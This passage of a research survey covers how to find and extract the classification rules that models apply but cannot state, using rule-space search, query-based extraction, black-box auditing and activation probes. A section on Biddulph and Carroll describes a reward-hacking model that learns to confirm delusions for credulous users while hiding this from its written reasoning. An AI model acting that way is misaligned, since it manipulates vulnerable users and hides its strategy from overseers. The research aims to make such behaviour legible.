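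All of these calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they are not if the model always mislabels one rare kind of input.

### Choosing which rules to test

A researcher can test every rule in a small grammar. Screening the 288 shape rules takes only 5,760 labels and produces a complete list of the gaps that the tests can detect. But grammars grow quickly. The first version of the grammar in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* has 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 programs, which would take about 2.6 million labels to screen. One family of rules in the second version has 88.4 million.

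For larger grammars, a researcher can estimate the share of gaps from a random sample. If 500 randomly chosen rules yield no gap, and the tests would have detected any that were there, the share is probably below 0.6%. But it depends heavily on how the researcher wrote the grammar. The 288 shape rules include only 18 single conditions, and longer combinations would soon outnumber everything else. Sampling the same number of rules of each kind and reporting the results for each kind separately is more informative.

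A language model can also propose rules, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the grammar. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, the model had to write its proposals in a restricted formal language. A program then compiled them, discarded any that conflicted with earlier observations, and tested the rest on four new cases. In a search for gaps, the same precautions would keep vague or contradictory rules out of the tests.

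A language model is likely to propose familiar rules, which the classifier is also likely to guess. If the same model proposes the rules and does the classifying, it has the vocabulary to state every proposed rule, so a later failure to state one is more interesting. But using the same model also steers the search away from rules that it finds awkward to express, and these may be the rules it more often applies without being able to state.

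Adaptive search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system that could serve as a template, although it looks for any kind of success or failure and not for articulation gaps. One model acts as a scientist and another, which may be a copy, as its subject. In each round the system does the following:

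1. It shows the scientist a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks.
2. The scientist writes a new kind of task as Python code, with a way to score it, and adjusts the difficulty after checking how easily the subject solves it.
3. The scientist compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the result goes into the archive.

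With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about $0.10 each. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks. People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid.

A search for gaps would need two changes to this design. First, the program should compare tasks by their labels. Lu and colleagues compare task descriptions, but two rules with different wording can give the same labels. Second, the automated judge should be less likely to accept wrong answers. Theirs accepted wrong answers somewhat more often than it rejected right ones, and a judge that accepts wrong statements of a rule would hide real gaps.

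The archive would then hold rules with their scores, and the program would vary the highest-scoring ones. Suppose it finds a gap for "circle or blue, but not both". It can change a feature ("circle or green, but not both"), change the connection ("circle or blue") or add a condition. If the gap persists when the features change but disappears with an ordinary "or", the model probably has trouble stating the connection. A random sample would seldom include enough similar rules to show this.

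An adaptive search cannot estimate how common gaps are, because it searches near gaps it has already found. It can also waste most of its effort around a false gap, so each gap should pass the second test before the program starts to vary it. A reasonable plan is to first estimate how common gaps are from a random sample of each kind of rule, and then search near the confirmed gaps.

### Existing tools and rule spaces

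In 2024, a developer using the name eggsyntax published code for the middle part of the procedure, titled *Testing LLMs' Ability to Learn and Articulate Classification Rules*. The user describes a task, and a language model writes labeled examples of it. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sees some of the examples and labels others. In the sample script, the model sees 10 examples and labels 40, and the program asks it to explain its strategy only if it gets at least 90% right.

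This threshold cuts down on questions about rules the model has not learned, but it is lenient. A classifier with 85% accuracy gets at least 36 out of 40 right about a quarter of the time. The language model that writes the examples can also mislabel them. Labeling them with a program avoids this for rules like "contains a digit". The code handles one task at a time, and its documented functions return the model's explanation without grading it. To search many rules, a user would have to add a rule generator, a grader and a second test.

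*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from December 2024, has a more varied set of 60 candidate rules about lists of whole numbers. The researchers tested 11 models on ten of these rules. Each model saw three lists that followed the rule. For up to 19 rounds, it could then propose five lists and learn which ones followed the rule. On average, the models discovered 11% of the rules. Four models discovered none, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, discovered four.

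Nobody tested whether the models could label lists correctly, so these low scores are not evidence of articulation gaps. About a quarter of the failures were replies in an invalid format. Many others came from models that kept testing lists that fit their hypothesis, or that added exceptions to a failed hypothesis instead of dropping it.

The rules would suit a search because most fit in a sentence and a program can check them. They include "the number of elements in the list must be prime" and "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". A grader should compare labels rather than wording, since the same rule can be stated in different ways. For example, a list has an odd number of odd numbers exactly when its sum is odd, so "the sum is odd" correctly states the second rule. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rules probably appear in the models' training data, which makes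 lucky guesses more likely.

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a space of rules that change one string into another, and a researcher can control its difficulty precisely. For example, the rule "b becomes a after ba" changes "bab" into "baa". The difficulty depends on the size of the alphabet, the number of rules in the transformation, and the length k of the stretch of text that a rule can depend on. With four letters and k = 4, there are 4⁴ = 256 such stretches, and the formula Hua and colleagues use gives 2,763,520 ways to choose three of them.

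The generator avoids redundant rules. It would not combine "b becomes a after a" with "b becomes a after aa", because the first already covers the second. It also ensures that at least one rule requires the full length k. The examples always include a set sufficient to determine the transformation, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer.

With four letters, k = 4 and three rules, the best model tested was OpenAI's o3-mini. On the class of transformations that depend only on the input, it recovered 73% of the individual rules, but its complete answer reproduced all the examples for only one out of ten transformations. The other five models' answers never reproduced all the examples. Models also did worse as the number of examples grew, so a search should try more than one number of examples.

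InductionBench tests whether models can state the rules but not whether they can produce the outputs for new strings, so as it stands it cannot reveal whether a model can apply a rule it cannot state. A researcher could turn it into a classification task by showing pairs of strings and labeling each pair True if the second string is the correct output for the first.

A study of randomly sampled formal languages has the opposite limitation. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested whether models can learn such languages but did not ask them to state the rules. Each language is the set of strings accepted by a machine with three states. The machine moves between states as it reads the letters a, b and c, and it accepts a string if it ends in a state designated as accepting. One such machine treats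 the letters as 0, 1 and 2 and tracks the remainder when their sum is divided by 3.

In one of the two tasks, the model reads 30 letters, each followed by a 0 or 1 that shows whether the machine would accept the string so far. The model has to supply the last digit, which is missing. Models up to GPT-5 did worse than n-gram models, which predict the next symbol from only the last few. Most of these languages would therefore probably have failed the classification screen with the models of 2025.

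Gupta and colleagues count 78,786 three-state machines, but many define the same language. In about a quarter of the machines, either all states accept or none do, so every string gets the same label. Removing duplicates leaves 42,042 languages, including the one that accepts every string and the one that accepts none. Any two of these languages differ on some string of at most four letters, so a program can find the duplicates by comparing labels on the 121 strings of that length or shorter.

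These languages also show that a rule can be short in one notation and long in another. A table with nine transitions describes any of the machines completely, but for most of them an equivalent English sentence would be long and hard to follow. A researcher who uses these languages should either accept a table as the answer or keep only the languages that have a simple description, such as "contains an even number of a's".

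Two other collections could supply rules. Petty (2026) describes RELIC, which randomly generates grammars of a chosen complexity, together with strings that do and do not fit them. RELIC includes the grammar in the model's prompt, so a search would have to leave the grammar out. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science* has a library of card rules, from "only red cards" to "same suit as previous OR rank differs by exactly 2". The library sorts the rules by type, which would help a researcher sample each type equally.

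### Kinds of rule that look promising

A rule is most likely to reveal a gap if the model can learn it from examples but has trouble finding or wording a description of it. These requirements conflict, because much of what makes a rule hard to describe also makes it hard to learn.

Rules of the form "one or the other, but not both" are an obvious place to start, since GPT-4 stated these worst in the shapes experiment. Suppose half of all strings contain "lizard", half contain a digit, and the two are independent. Under the rule "contains 'lizard' or a digit, but not both", each condition alone matches the label on only half of the strings. A model that builds its description from the features that best predict the label will therefore have no feature to start from, even though the full rule is easy to state in English.

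Candidate rules can also involve relations between items, such as "same color as another object" or "each number lies between the two before it". Of the GPT-4 statements that Loo and colleagues checked for relational rules, only 4.4% mentioned a relation, and none of those was correct. The people who learned the same rules in the original experiment also gave descriptions that were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to apply.

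But relational rules were also hard to learn. Gemma-7B, the most accurate of the ten models that Loo and colleagues tested, labeled 78.4% of the later objects correctly, close to the human average of 79.2%. Both figures are well below the 98% that a search would require, so these rules are useful only with a model that learns them much better than the models of 2024 did.

Parity rules depend on whether a count is odd or even. Each item can reverse the label, so a model that overlooks one will usually be wrong. No partial rule will pass the screen, so a model that passes has probably learned something very close to the full rule. In de Wynter's study, the best language model reached only 90% on "contains an even number of zeros". A model that counts in writing would do better, but it would then have written down most of the rule.

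Character-level rules, such as "the third letter of the first word is a vowel", may produce gaps for a different reason. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they do not receive the spelling directly. Lu and colleagues mention a well-known example, models miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A fine-tuned model might learn which chunks go with which label but still describe the strings by their topic. The researcher should test it on words absent from training, because a model that has memorized a list of words does not hold the spelling rule.

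Some larger-scale evidence comes from ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must produce the missing half of a new pair. A solver can write a program that fits the examples or predict the missing grid directly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that these two approaches solved significantly different sets of puzzles. The best entries that used only one approach scored around 40% with either approach. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) also found the approaches complementary.

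Separate systems did the direct prediction and the program writing. A puzzle that only direct prediction solved therefore resembles an articulation gap, but it doesn't show that any one system could apply a rule it couldn't state. To test for that, a researcher could give a single model both tasks on these puzzles.

How a model learns a rule may matter as much as the kind of rule. The strongest current models can probably work out most short rules when they have the examples in the prompt and time to reason. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, identified about 97% of the rules in ICLWorld when it could choose from a list. Rules learned in fine-tuning look more promising for this search, because the model has to state them without the examples. Ryd's table lookup, perhaps the best candidate so far, was learned this way.

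Fine-tuning makes the search take much more compute, because 500 rules would ordinarily need 500 training runs. One way to reduce the number of runs is to give each rule a meaningless name and teach many of them to the same model, as Treutlein and colleagues did with 19 functions. Rules learned together may interfere with one another, so a gap found this way would need a second test on a model trained on that rule alone.

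## Extracting a rule from inputs and outputs

A researcher who searches a space of candidate rules writes every rule herself, so she can check whether the classifier states it correctly. For most classifiers in use, nobody has written the rule down. But a classifier that cannot state its rule still labels any input it receives, so an outside procedure can send it inputs, record the labels and build an explicit rule that reproduces them.

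### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is an extracted rule's agreement with the classifier, and accuracy is its agreement with the true labels, so a perfectly faithful rule makes every mistake the classifier makes.

With two possible labels, the two measures have a simple connection. If the rule and the classifier disagree about an input, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, φ the rule's fidelity, and c the share of all inputs on which the two disagree and the rule is right. Then

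accuracy of the rule = a + c − (1 − φ − c) = a + φ − 1 + 2c.

One network in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) recognizes promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The network classifies about 90.6% of sequences correctly. The rule extracted from it classifies about 87.6% correctly but agrees with the network on only 85.7%, so it predicts the correct labels slightly better than it predicts the network's answers. By the formula, c is about 6%, which is the share of sequences where the rule is right and the network is wrong. These sequences raise the rule's accuracy but lower its fidelity.

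### Growing a tree by asking the network

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, in which each end point, or leaf, carries a label. Ordinary algorithms such as C4.5 grow a tree from a fixed set of labeled examples. Every test divides the examples, so the lower tests rest on very few of them. TREPAN can ask the network to label more inputs wherever it runs short:

1. It replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's labels and starts with a single leaf.
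2. It picks the leaf with the most room for improvement, which is the share of inputs that reach the leaf times the share of those that the leaf gets wrong. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and gets 10% of them wrong scores 0.04. It goes ahead of one that receives 5% and gets 40% wrong, which scores 0.02.
3. It makes up new inputs that would reach this leaf and has the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples there.
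4. It finds the single test that best separates the labels, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, in the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
5. It replaces the leaf with that test and two new leaves. If further queries show that nearly all inputs at a new leaf get the same label, TREPAN does not divide that leaf again.
6. It returns to step 2 until no leaf needs dividing or the tree has 15 tests.

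The combined tests in step 4 keep the tree small. TREPAN can express "at least two of a, b and c" in one test, while an ordinary tree needs five.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Tests in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
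| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoters task could be due to chance. C4.5 learned from the true labels, while TREPAN learned from the network's imperfect labels but could generate as many of them as needed by querying the network.

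The made-up inputs are a weakness because TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, ignoring most relationships between features. It may test a heart-disease network on combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no patient has, and part of the tree may then describe how the network treats those combinations.

### Extracting an automaton with two kinds of query

A decision tree works well for inputs with a fixed list of features, but poorly for a parity rule such as "contains an even number of a's". A tree that tests one letter at a time must contain 1,023 tests to apply this rule to strings of ten letters, and no finite tree of this kind can apply it to strings of every length. A finite automaton, the kind of machine Gupta and colleagues sampled at random, can do so with two states.

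*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to extract automata from recurrent networks. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each symbol. L* learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it requests the label of one string. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is correct or supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton labels wrongly.

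Suppose a network has learned "contains an even number of a's" for strings of a's and b's. L* begins with membership queries:

| String | Network's label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | True | This is the starting state |
| a | False | No state so far has this label, so L* adds a second state |
| b | True | Reading b leaves the machine in the starting state |
| aa | True | Reading a in the second state leads back to the start |
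| ab | False | Reading b leaves the machine in the second state |

After five queries, L* has determined where each letter leads from each state. It proposes an automaton that switches state on every a, stays in the same state on every b, and accepts a string if it ends in the starting state. If the equivalence query returns no counterexample, L* stops.

Now suppose the network accepts only strings with zero or two a's. All five labels stay the same, so L* proposes the same automaton, but this time "aaaa" is a counterexample. L* uses it to find strings it had wrongly assigned to the same state. It ends with four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more a's.

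The network can answer membership queries by labeling strings. Equivalence queries are harder, since nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every possible string. Random strings can be used to search for differences, but Weiss and colleagues found a faster method that uses the network's internal states. They divide these states into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as a state of a second, cruder automaton. They then run this automaton and L*'s automaton on the same strings, and check the network's labels where the two conflict. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they have a counterexample. If the cruder one was wrong, they split the region responsible and try again. Checking the labels ensures that every counterexample is real, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

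The method recovered all seven languages in a standard set of small test cases, in under two seconds each. It also showed that some networks had not learned the intended rule despite their high scores. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognize simple email addresses, and it labeled all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method soon found that the network also accepted the invalid address "25.net".

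They compared their counterexamples with random ones on two networks that recognize balanced parentheses. Using their counterexamples, they extracted automata that handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Using random strings, they extracted automata that handled only two or three levels and agreed with one network on 87% of the training strings and with the other on 94%. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses, so testing an automaton on them rarely shows that it can't handle deep nesting.

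The membership queries would also work on a language model, but a large vocabulary requires many more of them, because L* has to try every symbol from every state. Learning "contains an even number of W's" takes five membership queries with a two-letter alphabet and 2,001 with a vocabulary of a thousand words.

### Letting a language model propose the rule

TREPAN can only produce trees and L* can only produce automata. A short program can express a much wider range of rules, and in principle it doesn't take many examples to find the right one. If some program of L characters gives the correct labels, and a search returns the first program that fits m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

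[L log |Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m,

where |Σ| is the number of characters to choose from. For L = 10, |Σ| = 128 and δ = 5%, about 1,140 examples guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. But there are 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, strings of that length to try.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use a language model to avoid the exhaustive search. They introduced the method in 2025 as LLM-ERM and now call it LLM-PV, for "propose and verify". They start with 200 labeled examples. The language model sees 100 of them and writes up to five Python programs that might produce the labels. An ordinary program runs each candidate on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If it makes no errors, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 4.5%, after allowing for the choice among five.

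The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because a wrong program usually fails the check. If the model writes a correct program half the time, at least one of five attempts will be correct 97% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 13 rules. The table shows the accuracy for six of them on new 100-digit inputs, where guessing would score 50%. "With tools" means that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could run code.

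| Rule | Best fine-tuned small model | GPT-5 labels the inputs, with tools | GPT-5 writes programs, without tools | GPT-5 writes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the digits | 51% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three unknown positions | 51% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Parity of ten unknown positions | 51% | 79% | 50% | 100% |
| The number is prime | 59% | 62% | 53% | 100% |
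| The number plus 47 is prime | 60% | 56% | 64% | 81% |
| Parity of the number's SHA-256 code | 51% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

The small models had the same 200 examples. The researchers also gave them 100,000 examples for two rules in this table, ten-position parity and primality, but their accuracy still wasn't much above chance. GPT-5 needed tools for most of the rules, presumably because finding ten relevant positions among a hundred takes a lot of calculation. With tools, it wrote perfect programs for rules that it applied poorly when labeling inputs directly. This is the reverse of an articulation gap, though the comparison favors the programs because the method kept the best of five.

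SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input so that changing one digit changes the result unpredictably. The last rule is short to write down, but no partial version of it does better than chance, so the examples contain no clues to it. A classifier could in principle follow a rule like this, and methods that use only inputs and labels would probably not find it.

Parity and primality are also textbook topics, so a language model is likely to propose them. Adding 47 before testing for primality barely lengthens the program, but accuracy fell from 100% to 81%.

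### Where correct hypotheses get lost

Another method, "hypothesis search", has a language model write the rule in English first and then turn it into code. Ruocheng Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), Parab, Lu and colleagues applied it to 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another, such as "order all the unique elements from largest to smallest". For each rule, the model writes 64 hypotheses and condenses them to eight. It then writes eight programs for each of the eight, and revises any that fail on the examples up to three times. The method learned roughly as many rules as people did, and more than GPT-4o did when it wrote programs directly, but one task could take 257 calls to the model.

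Parab and colleagues then checked the results at each stage. At least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct in 46.4% of trials, but only 34.5% of trials still had a correct one after the condensing step, so that step lost about a quarter of the correct answers. But the final program gave the right output for a new list in 62% of trials.

| English hypotheses | Final program correct on the new list |
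|---|---|
| Correct one found and kept | 95.9% |
| Correct one found, then dropped | 75.3% |
| None correct | 37.0% |

The last row shows that the system often wrote a working program after failing to describe the rule in English. Some of these successes are probably less impressive than they look, because each trial had only one new list, which a wrong program can get right by luck. The language model that judged the English hypotheses may also have rejected some correct ones with unusual wording. Still, a researcher who wants a statement of a classifier's rule should ask for it in both English and code, and test all the hypotheses before discarding any, which takes little effort when a program does the testing.

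### When the labels come from a classifier

Both studies used labels from a known rule. To extract a rule from a classifier, a researcher would use the classifier's labels instead, which changes the task in several ways.

A researcher studying a trained classifier can choose the inputs and get labels for them easily. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) distinguishes a model that only receives random observations of a black box from one that can also query it. The paper also lets the model guess an output and ask whether the guess is right. With a classifier, the researcher can generate inputs on which the leading candidate rules disagree, then use the classifier's labels to choose between them.

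She also has no guarantee that a short rule exists. Singhal and colleagues' mathematical bound assumes that some short program gives all the labels. A trained classifier may instead follow a simple rule most of the time, with many exceptions.

Finally, the extracted rule has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If a spam filter ignores every message that contains a 7, the rule has to include that exception. A language model's bias toward sensible rules helped it find primality, but may make exceptions like this harder to find.

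Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested whether a current language model, GPT-6 Astra, can find such oddities. They trained eight models on records of stroke patients to predict death or disability, then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies, for example, understated the risk for a certain group of patients by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. GPT-6 Astra had access only to the predictions, which it could request for any imaginary patient. It examined each model three times.

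It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68 of those 69. It also wrote a formula to reproduce each model's predictions. Because the predictions are numbers, not labels, Liu and Yang measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the predictions that the formula explained, which averaged 97.6%. A simpler formula that they fitted by a standard method explained 95.9%.

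The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra finds unexpected kinds. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of those that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count, and 15% did not appear at all in the model being examined. Claims about a classifier therefore need checking with further queries, even when they come from one of the strongest models available.

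This study also shows why fidelity and accuracy need separate tests. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models. Only 11% held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Most of the others were probably noise the models had learned, so a correct description of the models would include them even though they are not true of stroke.

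### Searching for a prompt

Researchers can also test an extracted rule by putting it in a language model's prompt and checking whether that model then behaves like the trained one. Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll built a method on this idea to study reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

In one of the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights are watching them. The model earns reward for agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically and for giving sensible answers to skeptical ones. A model trained this way in effect learns to classify users, but it rarely mentions this in its written reasoning.

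To get the strategy into words, Biddulph and Carroll left the model's weights alone and improved its prompt, using an existing program called GEPA:

1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, without any training on the task, answers some questions using the current prompt.
2. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.2, reads the answers and their scores and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores better on the same questions, GEPA tests it on a separate set and adds it to a pool.
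4. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, favoring those that do best on some of the separate questions, and repeats the process.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph, 2026) includes one of the resulting prompts, which is a classification rule in plain English that a person can read, test or delete. It instructs the model to look at how the user has handled advice before. The model should debunk the idea if the user consults professionals or checks facts, and confirm it if the user acts on advice without review.

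The method may not recover a particular model's rule, because GEPA looks for a prompt that earns a high reward, which need not make the untrained model answer like the trained one. In some runs, Biddulph and Carroll also guided the rewriting by showing the stronger model answers from a version of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning, but they still scored prompts by reward. Two models can earn the same reward with different answers, and in two of the three settings no prompt earned as much as the trained model did. To extract a classifier's rule, a researcher could instead score prompts by fidelity, meaning how closely the labels they produce match the classifier's own.

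Optimized prompts also tend to contain instructions that have no effect. To remove these, Biddulph and Carroll had a language model propose passages to cut and kept the shorter prompts that still scored well. Occasionally, a prompt influenced the model in ways a reader would not expect. For example, after they removed the description of a reward hack, leftover phrases sometimes still produced the hack indirectly.

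In the discussion of *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Biddulph suggested using his method to find reasoning that models do not put into words. He pointed out that using one prompt for all questions has an advantage, because a model that explains each answer separately could simply include the answer in the explanation. Another commenter replied that the trained model itself still states nothing, and proposed testing whether it could by checking if a model trained on the task writes better prompts for it than an untrained one does.

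### Describing the difference between two models

A researcher may want to know how two classifiers differ, for instance a model before and after fine-tuning. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, give a language model a sample of inputs with both classifiers' labels and ask it to describe the differences. To grade the description, they show it to a second language model along with one classifier's labels for new inputs, and have that model predict the other classifier's labels.

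They tried this on small classifiers for medical and car data. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20–25% of inputs, the predictions were up to 80% correct, or 90% when the describing model could also read the trees' structure.

The 80% is close to what can be achieved without any description. If two classifiers disagree on 20–25% of inputs, copying one classifier's labels predicts the other's with 75–80% accuracy. The separate scores for agreement and disagreement are more useful. For one set of logistic regression models, which add up weighted features, predictions based on Gemini's descriptions were right on 83% of the inputs where the two classifiers agreed and 64% of those where they differed, or about 79% overall. The descriptions therefore hardly improved on copying overall, although they did help to locate some of the differences.

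The language models in that study date from 2024. A fairer test would use newer models and more inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. A random sample consists mostly of inputs on which they agree, but a researcher who can query both can collect as many disagreements as she likes.

### A cue that eye doctors had not noticed

For some classifiers, people start without a candidate rule. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex with high accuracy from a photograph of the retina, the back of the eye. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information, and the network output only a label, with no explanation.

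In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to identify the cue. They trained their own network to tell men's eyes from women's, studied images that highlighted the areas it relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between the two. They then measured these differences in new photographs. Five appeared again in two further sets, including more branches in the blood vessels of male eyes and a darker area around the optic nerve. Eye doctors whose guesses had been no better than chance did much better after learning about these features.

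The tests showed that the five features differ between male and female eyes and that people can use them. They did not measure how much of the network's performance the features explain. To find out, a researcher could build a classifier from the five features alone and measure its fidelity to the network, especially on the photographs that the network gets wrong.

### What high fidelity leaves open

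A faithful rule can be too long to be useful. GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the stroke models had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the simpler formula. After about three minutes, Weiss and colleagues' method had proposed a 134-state automaton for the email network that still labeled the training strings hardly better than guessing. TREPAN avoids this by stopping at 15 tests, which lowers fidelity. Length also matters for the articulation gap, because a classifier can't be expected to state its rule in a sentence if the shortest faithful version has 128 terms.

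Fidelity is an average, so common inputs dominate it. If a classifier labels 5% of inputs True, the rule "always False" has 95% fidelity. One of the automata for balanced parentheses reached 94% although it failed beyond three levels of nesting. Researchers should therefore report fidelity separately for inputs the classifier labels True, inputs it labels False, and out-of-distribution inputs.

Even a rule with perfect fidelity may not be the one the classifier uses. Any method that uses only inputs and labels will extract the rule "contains a digit" both from a network with one internal state for all digits and from a network with a separate detector for each digit. Finding out which network holds that rule in the causal sense requires examining their internal states.

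## Extracting a rule from internal activations

A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can look for the state that produces the labels, change it, and check whether the labels change as the rule predicts. This test gives direct evidence about whether the classifier holds the rule in the causal sense. It may also help explain an articulation gap, since the model may have no single state for the rule, or may have one that doesn't influence what it writes.

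### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, its activations include a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an input of ten tokens produces 320 lists, each with 4,096 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as its input. Most probes are linear, so they compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. To find out whether the activations contain information about whether a string has a digit, a researcher records them for a few thousand strings, trains a probe on some of the strings without changing the language model, and tests it on the rest.

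If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to recover, but the model may not use it. In an extreme example, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) strongly disturbed the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. Before training, when the weights were still random, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something.

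### How J-Miner builds a rule

A linear probe is a rule of a kind, but nobody can read 4,096 weights on unnamed numbers. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, build rules from a few variables that have words for names. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam in text messages or sarcasm in headlines. They then extracted a rule from each classifier:

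1. **Turn activations into words.** A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next token. J-Miner applies this step to earlier layers too, after a correction for what the later layers would do on average. At each position in the text, it keeps the three highest-scoring tokens in each of the last ten layers.
2. **Define the variables.** The variable "cash" is on for a message if "cash" is among those tokens at any position in any of the ten layers. J-Miner leaves out words from the prompt and the names of the labels, such as "spam".
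3. **Rank the variables.** It favors variables that are on much more often for one of the classifier's labels than for the other, and drops any that are on for fewer than 3% of inputs.
4. **Fit a rule to the top K variables.** One form joins up to five variables with "and", "or" and "not". The other is a scorecard, which adds a weight for each variable that is on and answers True if the total, plus a constant, is above zero.
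5. **Test the rule.** The variables and weights stay fixed while the researchers compare the rule's labels with the classifier's on new texts.

The ranking has a simple justification. Suppose a variable is on for a share π₁ of the inputs that the classifier labels True and a share π₀ of those it labels False. If both labels count equally, the best rule that uses only this variable has a fidelity of

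½ + ½|π₁ − π₀|.

A variable that is on for 80% of the True inputs and 10% of the False ones therefore gives a fidelity of 85%.

The table shows the scorecards' fidelity on new texts. For comparison, the last column gives scorecards that use 16 words from the text itself.

| Task | 1 variable | 4 variables | 16 variables | 64 variables | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 92.3% |
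| Formality | 83.3% | 92.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment in tweets | 69.8% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 66.3% |

With 16 variables, fidelity is at least 90% on spam, formality and toxicity. Sarcasm is much harder to compress, and even 64 variables leave about one label in six unexplained.

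The classifiers are right about 86–98% of the time, so a rule that predicted the correct answers would also have high fidelity. The classifiers' mistakes are a better test. Across the six tasks they made 281, and the 16-variable rules reproduced 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the rules based on words in the text. When Gao and colleagues kept the variables but refitted the weights to the correct answers, the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes, so most of the errors are already present in the variables. In these cases, the variables apparently misrepresent the text, and the rule combines them sensibly.

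### Whether a person can read the variables

The names are readable. On the four tasks where Gao and colleagues checked, 63 of the 64 variable names were complete English words. Without the correction in step 1, only 24 were, and most of the rest came from other scripts.

But the names are misleading if taken literally. On average, when a variable was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was on because of "soooo". In a toxic comment, "hate" was on because of "dark" and "shameless". When the researchers counted a variable only if its word was also in the text, and refitted the rules, average fidelity fell from 88.8% to 63.3%.

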